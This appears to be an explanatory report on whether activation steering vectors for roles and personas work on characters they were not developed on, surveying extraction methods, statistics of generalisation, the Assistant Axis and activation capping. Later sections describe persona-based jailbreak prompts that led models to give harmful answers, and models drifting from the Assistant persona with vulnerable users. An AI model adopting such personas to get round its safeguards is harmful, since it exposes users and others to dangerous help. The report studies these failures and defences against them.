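# Does activation steering for roles and personas work on characters it was not developed on?

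## Steering vectors, roles and what counts as an unseen character

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the values the model computes internally as it generates text. The prompt and trained weights stay the same. Researchers have used it to make chat models more or less sycophantic, to have them answer as a lawyer or a pirate, and to keep them in the default Assistant persona, the helpful one a chat model shows when nobody assigns it another. In this report, a "character" is any role, persona, fictional figure or real person that a model can play. Researchers usually find the vector and set its strength on a limited set of characters, which leaves open whether it also works on others.

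Suppose a developer wants a model to stay in character more consistently. She collects answers from the model playing a pirate, a lawyer and a ghost, computes a vector from them, and adjusts its strength until the model stays in all three roles and still writes coherently. Then a user asks the model to play a nurse, a role she never tested. The vector may help with the nurse too, or it may do nothing. It could also make the nurse talk like a pirate.

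### What steering does inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, each list has 1,600 numbers. Each of the model's successive layers computes an update from a token's current list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds it to the current list. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token.

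Since all the layers add to the same stream, whatever a researcher adds at layer 20 is there for layer 21 and every later layer to read. The intervention is one line of arithmetic:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector (a list of numbers the same length as h) and α is the coefficient that sets how strongly v is applied. A negative α steers in the opposite direction.

The hard part is finding v. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) describes perhaps the clearest method for roles, using six occupations and two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

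1. Collect answers in role. A system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, tells the model to be, say, a mergers-and-acquisitions lawyer. The model then answers 90 questions, 15 from the lawyer's own field and 75 from the fields of the other roles.
2. Collect answers to the same questions in a reference condition, in this case the model's default prompt with no role.
3. Throw out weak answers. A second language model, the judge, scores each in-role answer from 0 to 3 for how well it expresses the role and from 0 to 100 for coherence. Only coherent answers with a role score of 2 or 3 stay.
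4. Average and subtract: v = (1/n) Σ [h_role(q) − h_ref(q)], summing over the n questions q that survive. Because both activations belong to the same question, most of what concerns the question cancels and what the role prompt added remains. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues also weight each answer by its score, and give the lawyer's own field and the other fields equal weight.
5. Remove the role prompt, ask something new, and add αv at the chosen layer for every token the model generates.

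In the best setting on Qwen, this raised the share of answers that the judge scored as coherent and fully in role from 9.3% to 32.0%. A random vector of the same size made no distinguishable difference, so the gain came from the vector's direction, not just from disturbing the activations. On Llama the largest gain was 7.0 points, so the recipe can have little effect even on the characters its developers used.

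### Where the choices enter

Every step of the recipe contains a decision, and a decision that suits a pirate may not suit a nurse.

A steering vector depends on its reference condition, the answers subtracted to build it. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a vector for altruism by subtracting answers that the model gave under instructions to be selfish, rather than answers under its default prompt. The two references are not interchangeable. Their model scored much the same with selfish instructions as with none, which led them to suspect that selfishness is not simply the opposite of altruism. A default prompt can also introduce an unintended difference. Qwen's contains a line about the model's own identity, and the role prompt replaces that line, so Sampedro Mazon and colleagues concede that their vectors may partly encode its absence.

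The answer filter can leave no answers to average. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) put the word "evil" into the system prompt of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model refused to produce examples, so the standard recipe had no input. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) kept a role only if at least ten answers passed their judge. This is sensible, but it removes the characters a model plays badly before anyone steers them, so the remaining ones are probably easier.

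Every later step that uses the judge's ratings also depends on the judge's preferences. In one of Sun and Zhang's games, the model decides how much to pay a player it has harmed. Strong steering tripled the judge's altruism rating but raised the sum offered by only half. A developer who tuned the steering strength on such ratings would be optimizing for how generous the model sounds rather than how much it pays.

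Researchers mostly find the layer to steer at by trying many. The layer where a property is easiest to read from the activations is not always the layer where it is easiest to steer. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found that Gemma-3-27B's preferences were easiest to read at layer 32 and easiest to steer at layer 23.

The coefficient is perhaps the most delicate setting. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 targets, including pirates, personality traits, formatting habits and famous scientists. As they raised the coefficient, expression of the target typically rose to a peak and then fell, while coherence kept falling throughout. The peak came at different coefficients for different targets. Some formatting habits gained from strong steering, while imitations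 of public figures deteriorated early. A coefficient tuned on one kind of target can therefore be too high for another. Coefficients also can't be compared directly across papers, because papers scale their vectors differently. Sun and Zhang multiply the raw vector by up to 5, whereas Sampedro Mazon and colleagues first rescale it to the typical size of an activation and then use 0.3.

### Where the method comes from

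Current steering methods grew out of a cruder procedure called activation addition, described by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They took a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the activations of one from those of the other, and added the difference while the model read an unrelated prompt. They ran many of their experiments on GPT-2-XL. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of pairs so that the quirks of any one pair would average out. Each pair was a multiple-choice question that ended once with the letter of the wanted answer and once with the other letter. (Later papers cite this work as Rimsky and colleagues, 2024.) In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which Zeng and colleagues describe as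 behavioural directions built from plain-language descriptions of traits such as sycophancy. The work of 2026 uses very different models and is broader in scope, but still relies on the same basic subtraction. Zeng and colleagues cover 53 traits, Lu and colleagues cover 275 roles, and *The Granularity Axis* (2026) studies a direction that orders social roles from micro to macro.

### Role vectors, trait vectors and shared directions

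The same subtraction can produce vectors for quite different purposes. A role vector is meant to make the model play one character, such as the lawyer above. Role vectors can be fairly specific. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues included a professor of corporations law among their six roles because it is similar to the lawyer, but on Qwen the two vectors pointed about 50 degrees apart.

A trait vector represents a disposition that many characters could share, such as altruism. Researchers often call it a persona vector, which is confusing because it need not involve a persona. To build an altruism vector, Sun and Zhang prepended five encouraging and five discouraging instructions to 50 moral dilemmas. They kept the pairs in which one answer scored at least 50 out of 100 for altruism and the other scored less, then averaged the differences in activations at layer 20 of Qwen 2.5-7B's 28 layers.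 In the Dictator Game, where the model receives $100 and decides how much to give away, it gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. Sun and Zhang did not use characters such as a pirate or a lawyer to build the vector, so any such character counts as unseen.

Other trait vectors are built from characters. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models role-play more than 2,100 characters and scored each on eight personality functions. The vector for a function is the mean activation of the ten highest scorers minus that of the ten lowest. Those twenty are development characters, even though the vector is named after a trait.

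A shared direction is one direction meant to have the same effect whichever character is active. A clear example is the Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues, which is the mean activation of the default Assistant minus the mean of the vectors for all roles that the model fully played. Their roles include pirate, lawyer and ghost. Adding the axis should move the model toward its default persona, and subtracting it should make the model more likely to take on a different one. The developer with the nurse problem also hopes to find a shared direction, but she has only three characters to derive it from.

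In practice, a role vector combines a direction common to all the roles with a part specific to one role. The common direction accounts for between 36% and 84% of the squared length of each of Sampedro Mazon and colleagues' six role vectors. In a test on Qwen, the role-specific part did most of the steering, with a gain of 16.9 points, compared with 4.4 for the common part and 22.8 for the whole vector. Adding a lawyer vector to another character therefore adds both the common part and the part specific to lawyers.

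### Three claims under the word "transfer"

The claim that steering transfers to new characters may mean any of three things, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

A direction transfers when a vector found on some characters has its intended effect while the model plays others. For example, Gilg and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear predictor, to predict from the model's activations how much the default Assistant likes a task, and used the probe's weights as a steering vector. They then gave the model other personas, including an evil one, and offered it pairs of tasks, adding the vector to the activations on one task's text and subtracting it from those on the other's. Across six persona prompts, the chance that the model chose a given task rose from about 5% at the most negative steering coefficient to about 95% at the most positive.

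The developer would succeed if, with the same vector, layer and coefficient, the steered nurse held her role more firmly than an unsteered nurse does. The gain should be about as large as the pirate's and larger than a random vector gives, and she should still be recognisably a nurse. The developer also needs to define the intended effect in advance. On open-ended prompts, Gilg and colleagues' vector appeared to make the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian. That is a success if the aim was to amplify whatever the active character values, but a failure if the aim was to produce one fixed behaviour.

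Testing whether a method transfers requires a new vector. The developer has the model answer as a nurse, then extracts a nurse vector from those answers with the procedure she settled on for the pirate, the lawyer and the ghost. The method transfers if this vector, at the old layer and coefficient, lets a judge who does not know which role to expect recognise the model as a nurse. In a test of this kind with six possible roles, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues' judge named the right one for 36.9% of steered answers on Qwen and 17.0% of unsteered ones. If the developer has to search for a new coefficient, the extraction procedure has transferred but the settings have not. Song, Parwani and colleagues ran one procedure on 275 roles and tried four coefficients on each. Most roles improved as the steering grew stronger, but 38 got worse on all six measures. They advise choosing the coefficient separately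 for each role, which is reasonable but makes each new role a development character for the purpose of setting the strength.

The most ambitious claim is that a usable nurse vector can be predicted without ever running the model as a nurse. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs parameters for another network, to turn a written description into a steering vector. On Gemma-2-9B, their best version scored 0.934 out of 2 for descriptions absent from its training and 1.091 for descriptions it had trained on. The descriptions are of concepts and styles, such as writing in C++ syntax, so the result shows that prediction is possible but not that it works for characters. A predicted nurse vector should do about as well as an extracted one. It should also do better than the vector of the closest character already available, perhaps a doctor,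 because otherwise prediction is no better than reusing an existing vector.

One of these claims can be true when the other is false. A pirate vector should fail as a direction for nurses, because it is meant to produce pirates, but the procedure that produced it may still work well on nurse answers.

### New to the vector or new to the model

An unseen character here is one that played no part in finding the direction or in choosing the layer, the coefficient or the scoring rules. The character may still be common in the model's training data. The nurse is unseen in the developer's project, for example, although any large model has been trained on a great deal of text about nurses. Marie Curie could be unseen in the same way. A character invented last week is absent from both the vector's development and the model's training data.

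In *FURINA*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared ten established characters with ten they invented, using prompts and no steering. Every model scored higher on the established characters, though in English the gap ranged from 0.04 points for Qwen3-8B to 19 points for DeepSeek-R1. So if a steered model plays an invented character worse than it plays a pirate, the vector may not be the cause. Comparing steered and unsteered answers for the same character is a fairer test.

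Steering can also work poorly for characters the model knows. Bas and Novak extracted vectors for public figures, including Curie and Einstein. Steering with these vectors scored 51.4 on average, while a plain prompt to the same model scored 89.1, so the model evidently knew these people. Bas and Novak conclude that steering has trouble supplying specific knowledge that is not already active in the context. But each vector came from answers about the figure it was meant to imitate, so these figures were not unseen, and the low score is not evidence that directions fail to transfer.

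The term "held-out" needs the same care, because it often refers to questions rather than characters. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues chose their layer and strength on one set of questions and kept calibration separate by a rule fixed in advance, which guards against tuning to particular questions. But they used the same six occupations for extraction, calibration and testing, so the 540 pairs of answers in each main comparison all come from those six roles.

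## Why a direction found on a few characters can fail on others

Testing a vector on the characters used to find it will usually overstate how well it works on other characters. Part of this overstatement shrinks as the developer uses more characters to find the vector, and a simple statistical model shows how quickly.

### Shared and peculiar parts

Suppose the developer extracts a separate vector for each character, the one that makes the model hold that particular role more firmly. Write the vector for character c as

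v_c = s + u_c

where s is the part that all characters share and u_c is peculiar to character c. Across the whole range of characters the peculiar parts average to zero, and each has an expected squared length of σ². The developer wants s but can't observe it directly, so she averages the vectors of N characters. This gives her s plus the average of N peculiar parts. Averaging shrinks these leftovers to an expected squared length of σ²/N, but some always remain.

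The average's effect on a character depends on how far the average points along that character's own vector. The inner product measures this by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. For an unseen character, its expected value is |s|², the squared length of s, because the peculiar parts left in the average are unrelated to hers. For a development character, it is |s|² + σ²/N, because the average includes one Nth of that character's peculiar part.

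If |s|² = 1 and σ² = 4, the part specific to each character is typically twice as long as the shared part. The last column below gives the cosine between the average and s for these values, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Development characters (N) | Inner product, development character | Inner product, unseen character | Cosine with s |
|---|---|---|---|
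| 3 | 2.33 | 1.0 | about 0.65 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | about 0.75 |
| 50 | 1.08 | 1.0 | about 0.96 |

With five characters, the developer's test shows almost twice the effect that a new character will get. The unseen column stays at 1.0, so the nurse gets the same push along s even when the sample is small. But a small sample also adds leftovers from the pirate, the lawyer and the ghost, which could be why the nurse starts talking like a pirate. With three characters, the leftovers have a squared length of 1.33, which is more than that of s itself. They probably also limit how hard the developer can steer, since a longer vector disturbs the activations more and the output will become incoherent at a lower coefficient.

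These numbers are illustrative. They depend on the model's assumptions that the developer draws her characters independently from the full range, that the shared part is one fixed direction, and that the effect of steering grows in proportion to the inner product. The cosines are approximations that work well when activations have thousands of entries.

Data from a speech model allow a rough check of the ratio of σ² to |s|². Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, used recordings of ten speakers to extract emotion directions from Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. The directions from five of the speakers had a cosine with those from the other five of 0.65 for anger and 0.60 for happiness. If we treat speakers as characters, the expected cosine is |s|²/(|s|² + σ²/5), so these values imply that σ² is about three times |s|². The true ratio is probably a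 little lower, because differences between recordings also contribute to the disagreement. This is weak evidence because voices are not characters, but it suggests that the ratio of four in the example is not absurd.

### More questions do not replace more characters

A developer who is short of characters may be tempted to ask each of them more questions. This helps with only one kind of error. Suppose each answer adds random noise of its own, with an expected squared length of 20. With N characters and M answers from each, the leftovers come to

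σ²/N + 20/(NM)

and more answers per character shrink only the second term. Five characters with 20 answers each leave 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0, for a cosine with s of about 0.71. Raising the number of answers to 1,200 per character brings the cosine to just under 0.75, and no number of further questions will take it higher. But if the developer spreads the original 100 answers over 50 characters, two from each, the leftovers fall to 0.28 and the cosine rises to 0.88. In this example 100 answers from many characters are worth more than 6,000 from a few.

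Lu and colleagues collected 1,200 answers for each of 275 roles by combining 240 questions with five system prompts. The number of roles, rather than the number of answers per role, keeps the first term small.

### When more characters do not help either

The first term shrinks only if the characters come from the whole range. If the developer picks only seafarers, their character-specific parts share a component, which averaging preserves along with s. If this seafaring component is at right angles to s and accounts for one of the four units of σ², an unlimited supply of seafarers gives a cosine of only 0.71, lower than five characters drawn at random from the whole range would give.

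Real lists are less lopsided, but they still depend on who or what wrote them. Lu and colleagues developed their list of 275 roles, which range from gamer to hive, iteratively with Claude Sonnet 4. If that model tends to leave out certain kinds of people, averaging over all 275 roles will not correct for it.

A vector can also encode what a character talks about. Pirates mention ships, so a vector from a pirate's answers will partly encode ships. Lu and colleagues found that the main directions along which their roles differ explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations from ordinary chat responses, and they attribute the rest to content and syntax. As a precaution, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences for each of five personality traits. The two sentences in a pair have the same length, topic and structure, so that as little as possible differs apart from the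 trait.

Another precaution is to remove unwanted components from a vector after computing it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, and computed a vector for each emotion. Content unrelated to emotion also affected the readings along these vectors, so the researchers found the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text and removed them from the vectors. They think some contamination probably remains.

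In the same work, a held-out test failed to reveal this problem. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to identify a speaker's emotion even when the speaker hides it. On held-out dialogues, it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and the researchers suspect that it had overfitted to quirks of the training dialogues. The held-out dialogues came from the same procedure and presumably had the same quirks.

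It also matters where in the text researchers read the activations. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 20 targets, such as mentioning cats or flattering the user, on three models. Vectors averaged over answers alone succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 48% for vectors read at the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that activations from when the model is about to do something are a better source than activations from what it has just written. The usual recipe for role vectors averages over the answer but keeps the role prompt in context. The most similar condition in their comparison succeeded 43% of the time, so averaging over the answer probably does not weaken role vectors much.

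### Settings that looked best on the same characters

Tuning also inflates the measured score, because the developer tries many settings and keeps the one that scores best. In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), a full search takes 110 steered runs, five for each layer. If all 110 settings were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would exceed the true one by about 2.5 standard errors, or five points if each score has a standard error of two points. The real inflation should be smaller, because neighbouring settings tend to score alike. The paper's shortcut picks a layer by how well the activations separate examples of the behaviour from counterexamples. That leaves five runs to compare, which cuts the inflation to about 1.2 standard errors under the same assumption. With the most reliable way of building the vectors, the shortcut still kept a median of 89% of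 the improvement from the best layer.

When researchers pick the steering setting that scores best, part of its score may be luck. Testing the setting on new questions removes that luck. But if they picked it using a pirate, a lawyer and a ghost, they can only find out whether it also works for a nurse by testing it on new characters.

This problem seems more serious in some settings than in others. Zeng and colleagues found that the best layer was nearly the same for almost all their traits, and they used layer 20 of Qwen3-8B for every pair of traits they combined. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), by contrast, the layers selected for five steering methods ranged from 11 to 25 for one behaviour on Qwen2.5-3B, although the methods' validation scores all lay between 0.835 and 0.864. When scores are that close, which layer scores highest may well be due to chance. According to *On the Limits of Steering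 Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), the coefficient may need tuning again each time the developer adds another trait. So a layer probably carries over to new characters more often than a coefficient does.

### Effects that depend on the active character

All of this assumes that a shared part exists. Suppose instead that the vector that works for half the characters is the exact opposite of the vector that works for the other half. Then s is zero, and a developer whose sample comes mostly from one half will find a direction that does well in her tests but has the opposite effect on characters from the other half.

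The effect of steering along a direction can also reverse within one model when the conversation changes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B that predicts whether the model is about to answer "yes" or "no" to a factual question. With no prior conversation, steering along it made "yes" more likely. After they replayed a conversation in which the model's replies promote the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describe the model as a god, the same steering made "no" more likely on questions about chakras. They had fitted the direction on both an empty context and one in which the user asks for the opposite of every true answer, but this did not keep its effect from reversing in the chakra conversation.

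The role the model plays seems to matter more than the topic. When Lampinen and colleagues had the model argue both sides of a debate about its own consciousness, its internal separation of true from false answers flipped back and forth with the side it was taking. Stories on similar themes had much less effect. The flips were clear in the 27B and 12B models and nearly absent in the 4B one, so experiments on small models may understate the problem. However, steering kept its usual effect after a different conversation about consciousness. The study covers only a handful of conversations, so it shows that a reversal is possible but gives little evidence of how often one occurs.

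### Many vectors can do the same job

Even a vector that works on every character tested need not be "the" direction for a role. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour cannot single out one vector as the right one. For small interventions, adding αv changes the model's next-token scores by about αJv, where J is a matrix describing how the later layers respond to small changes in the activation. If there is a vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, then

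J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ steers just as v does. The same goes for v plus any multiple of v₀, so v has infinitely many equivalents.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on two models and five traits, including formality and politeness. Adding a random unit vector perpendicular to v changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which is negligible by the usual convention. They also compared pairs of vectors extracted from the same examples by two different methods. The cosines between the paired vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet their effects never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

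The experiments support a weaker claim than the proof does, namely that quite different vectors can be about equally good at producing a behaviour. When the added vector was as long as v, it shifted the next-token scores by 54% to 105% as much as v itself did, so the outputs were clearly not identical. A small difference between two vectors' effects could also mean that neither did much. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) provides independent support for the weaker claim. Vectors built for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt on Llama 2 7B pointed in different directions but performed similarly.

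J depends on the prompt, so a component that has no effect while the model plays a pirate may have one while it plays a nurse. Two vectors can therefore do equally well on all of the developer's tests and still have different effects when the model plays the nurse, and the developer can't tell from the test data which to prefer. Venkatesh and Kurapath varied the topic and genre of their prompts, but not the role the model was playing.

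The result also limits what the developer can infer from her lawyer vector. She can say that it makes the model act like a lawyer, but not that the model represents lawyers this way or that a vector pointing in another direction must have a different effect. This applies to the cosines in the table above, too. A vector with a cosine of 0.75 to s could work almost as well as s if the leftovers mostly fall in directions that don't affect the later layers.

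### The case for needing only a few characters

The worked example assumed that the part peculiar to each character is large. With the proportions reversed, so that |s|² = 4 and σ² = 1, three characters give a cosine of 0.96, as high as fifty gave before. There is reason to think these proportions are sometimes more realistic.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate a large cast of characters during pretraining, when it first learns to predict text. Later training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the model reuses the same internal representations of traits such as sarcasm or secrecy for every character that has them. The paper cites earlier experiments in which researchers found representations that were active when people in a text were sycophantic or sarcastic. Adding these representations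 to the model's activations made the Assistant behave the same way.

The emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues behave similarly. They come from stories about invented characters, but steering with the "hostile" vector made the Assistant less inclined to choose an activity, and the "blissful" vector made it more inclined. When a text described two people in different moods and later referred back to one of them, the vector for that person's emotion became active again. The model evidently used the same set of emotion vectors for both people.

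In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for four traits from OLMo-3-7B at 17 points during pretraining. A model at that stage can't reliably follow a system prompt, so they had it continue a story about a character called Alex, who was described as evil or humorous, for example. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model, so a direction found on Alex also worked on the Assistant. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, which is another reason to be cautious about interpreting cosines. Some traits formed more slowly, and humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

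Marks and colleagues point out that this kind of evidence may lead researchers to overestimate how common reused representations are. Reused representations may be easier to interpret than ones the model learns later, in which case researchers will mostly find those that are reused.

Even if characters are made of reusable parts, s may not be large. A pirate and a nurse may both consist of familiar parts but have few in common. A direction for one part, such as sarcasm, should then work on either character, while an average over three characters will contain whatever parts those three share. The developer therefore needs only a few characters if holding a role firmly is itself a reusable part, but many if each character does it differently.

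## Maps of many roles: which directions they share

With only three characters, the developer can't tell which parts of her vector are specific to pirates and which reflect role-playing in general. If she had hundreds, she could use the variation among their vectors to find directions that many of them share. Two research groups did this in 2026 with different lists of roles, and each then steered along the main direction it found.

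### How to find the main directions

A role vector marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, one for each of its numbers. The vectors for N roles form a cloud of points, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which that cloud spreads out most. It first subtracts the average vector v̄ from every role vector v_c, which centres the cloud on zero. It then looks for the direction w, a vector of length 1, that makes

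(1/N) Σ ⟨v_c − v̄, w⟩²

as large as possible, where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. This quantity is the variance of the roles along w, and the direction that maximises it is the first principal component. The second component is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on.

If a few components account for most of the total variance, the roles differ mainly in a few ways. PCA doesn't label the components, so a researcher has to look at which roles lie at either end of each one and decide what separates them.

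PCA begins by subtracting the average, so its components leave out whatever all the roles have in common (the s in the earlier worked example). They describe the parts peculiar to each role and show whether those parts vary together.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues ran PCA on vectors for their 275 roles, taken from the middle layer of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. A judge model separated the answers in which the model fully took on a role from those in which it played along but still called itself an AI. A role with enough answers of each kind had two vectors, which gave a total of between 377 and 463 vectors per model. It took 4 components to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

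Researchers can't compare components across models number by number, because each model has its own internal coordinates. Lu and colleagues therefore compared the roles' positions along each component. On the first component, the correlation between any two models is above 0.92. Bards, ghosts and leviathans lie towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. On the second component, the correlation between Qwen and Llama is 0.89, and both models have swarms and hives at one end and teenagers and procrastinators at the other. Gemma's correlation with them is below 0.61. On the third component, the correlation between Qwen and Llama falls to 0.56, and Gemma's component is nearly unrelated to either. The three models therefore share one arrangement of roles, and Qwen and Llama perhaps share a second.

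The default Assistant lies near one end of the first component. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, it is 0.03 from the nearer end. On each of the next nine components, it is at least 0.27 from either end. Lu and colleagues therefore interpret the first component as similarity to the Assistant. They found a similar component when they used 240 traits instead of roles, with calm and methodical at one end and flippant and mercurial at the other.

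This arrangement seems to predate chat training. The researchers ran the base version of Gemma on the chat version's answers, and the first three components from the base version had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those from the chat version. Some of that similarity must come from using the same text for both versions.

For steering, Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis rather than the first component itself. In symbols, the axis is

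a = h̄_default − (1/N) Σ v_c

where h̄_default is the default Assistant's mean activation and v_c is that of a fully played role c. Apart from the sign, this is what the developer would get by averaging her pirate, lawyer and ghost vectors with the default Assistant as the reference. The axis has a cosine of more than 0.71 with the first component at the middle layer of all three models. That did not have to be so, since one comes from what the roles share and the other from how they differ. It means that much of the difference between roles lies in how far each is from the Assistant.

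The match may not hold in other models. In Llama 3.1 70B, the first principal component did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest, which is one reason Lu and colleagues recommend the formula above over PCA.

### Steering away from the Assistant and back

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles near its Assistant end, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer. Unsteered models usually still call themselves an AI when playing these roles, so steering could change how they identify themselves. The team combined four system prompts per role with five questions, such as "What is your name?", to make 1,000 prompts. A judge labelled each answer as coming from the Assistant, a human, a nonhuman character or a mystical speaker.

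All three models took on new identities more often when the researchers steered them away from the Assistant. Qwen, playing an economist, normally named the lab that developed it when asked where it came from, but under steering it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Gemma took on nonhuman identities more often than human ones, and Llama took on both equally often.

These 50 roles come from the original set, and only the system prompts were new. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers ranked the original roles by similarity to the axis and took the 50 with the highest average rank across the three models. Some of the 50 may not have entered the average used to compute the axis, because that average leaves out answers in which the model still calls itself an AI, as it often does in these roles.

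The overlap probably did little to inflate the result. Llama had the fewest vectors, 377, and at most 275 of them can come from partial role-play, so its average includes at least 102 roles. If the part specific to each role has four times the squared length of the shared part, as in the earlier example, including a role in the average raises its inner product with that average by at most 4%. The choice of roles and the scoring are more serious limitations. All 50 roles lie near one end of the map, and the judge recorded who seemed to be speaking, which is weak evidence of how well the model played a lawyer.

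Strong steering also produced a style unrelated to the assigned role. In the paper's examples for Llama, a researcher, a planner and an engineer all start talking about tapestries and the cosmos. This resembles the nurse who talks like a pirate, except that here the unwanted style comes from an average over a very large set of roles. The set includes ghosts, oracles and leviathans, so a set with more ordinary occupations might produce a less mystical style, though Lu and colleagues did not test this.

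An adversarial test came closer to using new characters. It used 1,100 prompts from a dataset that another group published in 2023, each telling the model to play someone likely to help with a harmful request, such as an eco-extremist or a human trafficker. The researchers did not use these personas to build the axis, although some closely resemble roles among the 275, which include a hacker and a smuggler. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of the prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% on the same questions without a persona.

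Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful responses, though the models rarely refused outright. When playing the eco-extremist, for instance, Llama suggested a boycott where it had previously recommended vandalism. This is good evidence that a direction can get a model out of character even for characters the direction was not developed on. Keeping a model in character may be harder, because the direction away from the Assistant has to differ for each persona, such as a nurse or a pirate.

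### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the Assistant can make a model less capable. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation only when it has moved too far from the Assistant:

h' = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a floor on the activation's projection on that axis, ⟨h, v⟩, which measures how Assistant-like the model is. Suppose τ is 10. If the projection is 7, the minimum in the formula is −3, so the formula adds 3v, which raises the projection to 10. If the projection is 12, the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change.

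The researchers measured projections for 912,000 answers from the default Assistant and from the model in other identities, and compared four capping thresholds. The 25th percentile worked best, and is roughly the average for default answers. Capping was useful only when it covered several layers at once, so the researchers chose layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

With these settings, harmful answers to the adversarial prompts fell by nearly 60%, while scores on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed. Anthropic, which employs several of the researchers, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its own summary.

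But the researchers chose the layers and the threshold using the same adversarial prompts and benchmarks that they report, so the adversarial personas were used to tune these settings, though not to build the axis. Luck in picking the best setting probably explains only a few percentage points of the reduction, since a rate measured on 1,100 prompts has a standard error of at most 1.5 percentage points, or somewhat more if prompts with similar personas succeed or fail together. It is less clear whether the same layers and threshold would suit other kinds of persona.

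Lu and colleagues also replayed four longer conversations with capping on. In one, Qwen plays an information broker who deals in insider trading. In the other three, the model has no assigned persona but gradually drifts away from the Assistant while talking to a user who is delusional, isolated or suicidal. Such drift was common in simulated conversations about therapy and the nature of AI, and much rarer in those about coding. Capping prevented the harmful replies in all four replays, which suggests that it is useful beyond the adversarial prompts, but four conversations are too few to show how often it works.

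Capping along the first principal component reduced harmful answers less than capping along the Assistant Axis did, even though the two directions had similar effects in the steering tests. Two vectors that have similar effects in one test may therefore differ in another, as one would expect from the argument about equivalent vectors.

### The Granularity Axis

*The Granularity Axis* applies the same approach to 75 social roles, 15 at each of five levels: individuals, local groups, organizations, institutions, and nations or global bodies. An overworked nurse is at the lowest level, a hospital administrator at the middle one and the president of the World Bank at the highest. The researchers reused Lu and colleagues' 240 questions, again with five prompts per role. To get their axis, they subtracted the mean of the role vectors in the two lowest levels from the mean of those in the two highest.

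In Qwen3-8B, this axis has a cosine of 0.972 with the first principal component, which accounts for 52.6% of the variance between roles. PCA was not given the five levels, so social scale is the main way these 75 roles differ. The average positions of the levels along the axis are 0.5, 11.1, 17.3, 22.6 and 23.3. The middle level falls in the right place even though it was not used to build the axis, while the top two are hardly distinguishable. Results are similar in Llama-3.1-8B, with a cosine of 0.960 and a share of 42.5%. In the larger Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the levels stay in the same order, but the first component's share of the variance falls to 46.0% and 31.2%, so larger models may spread the differences between roles over more directions.

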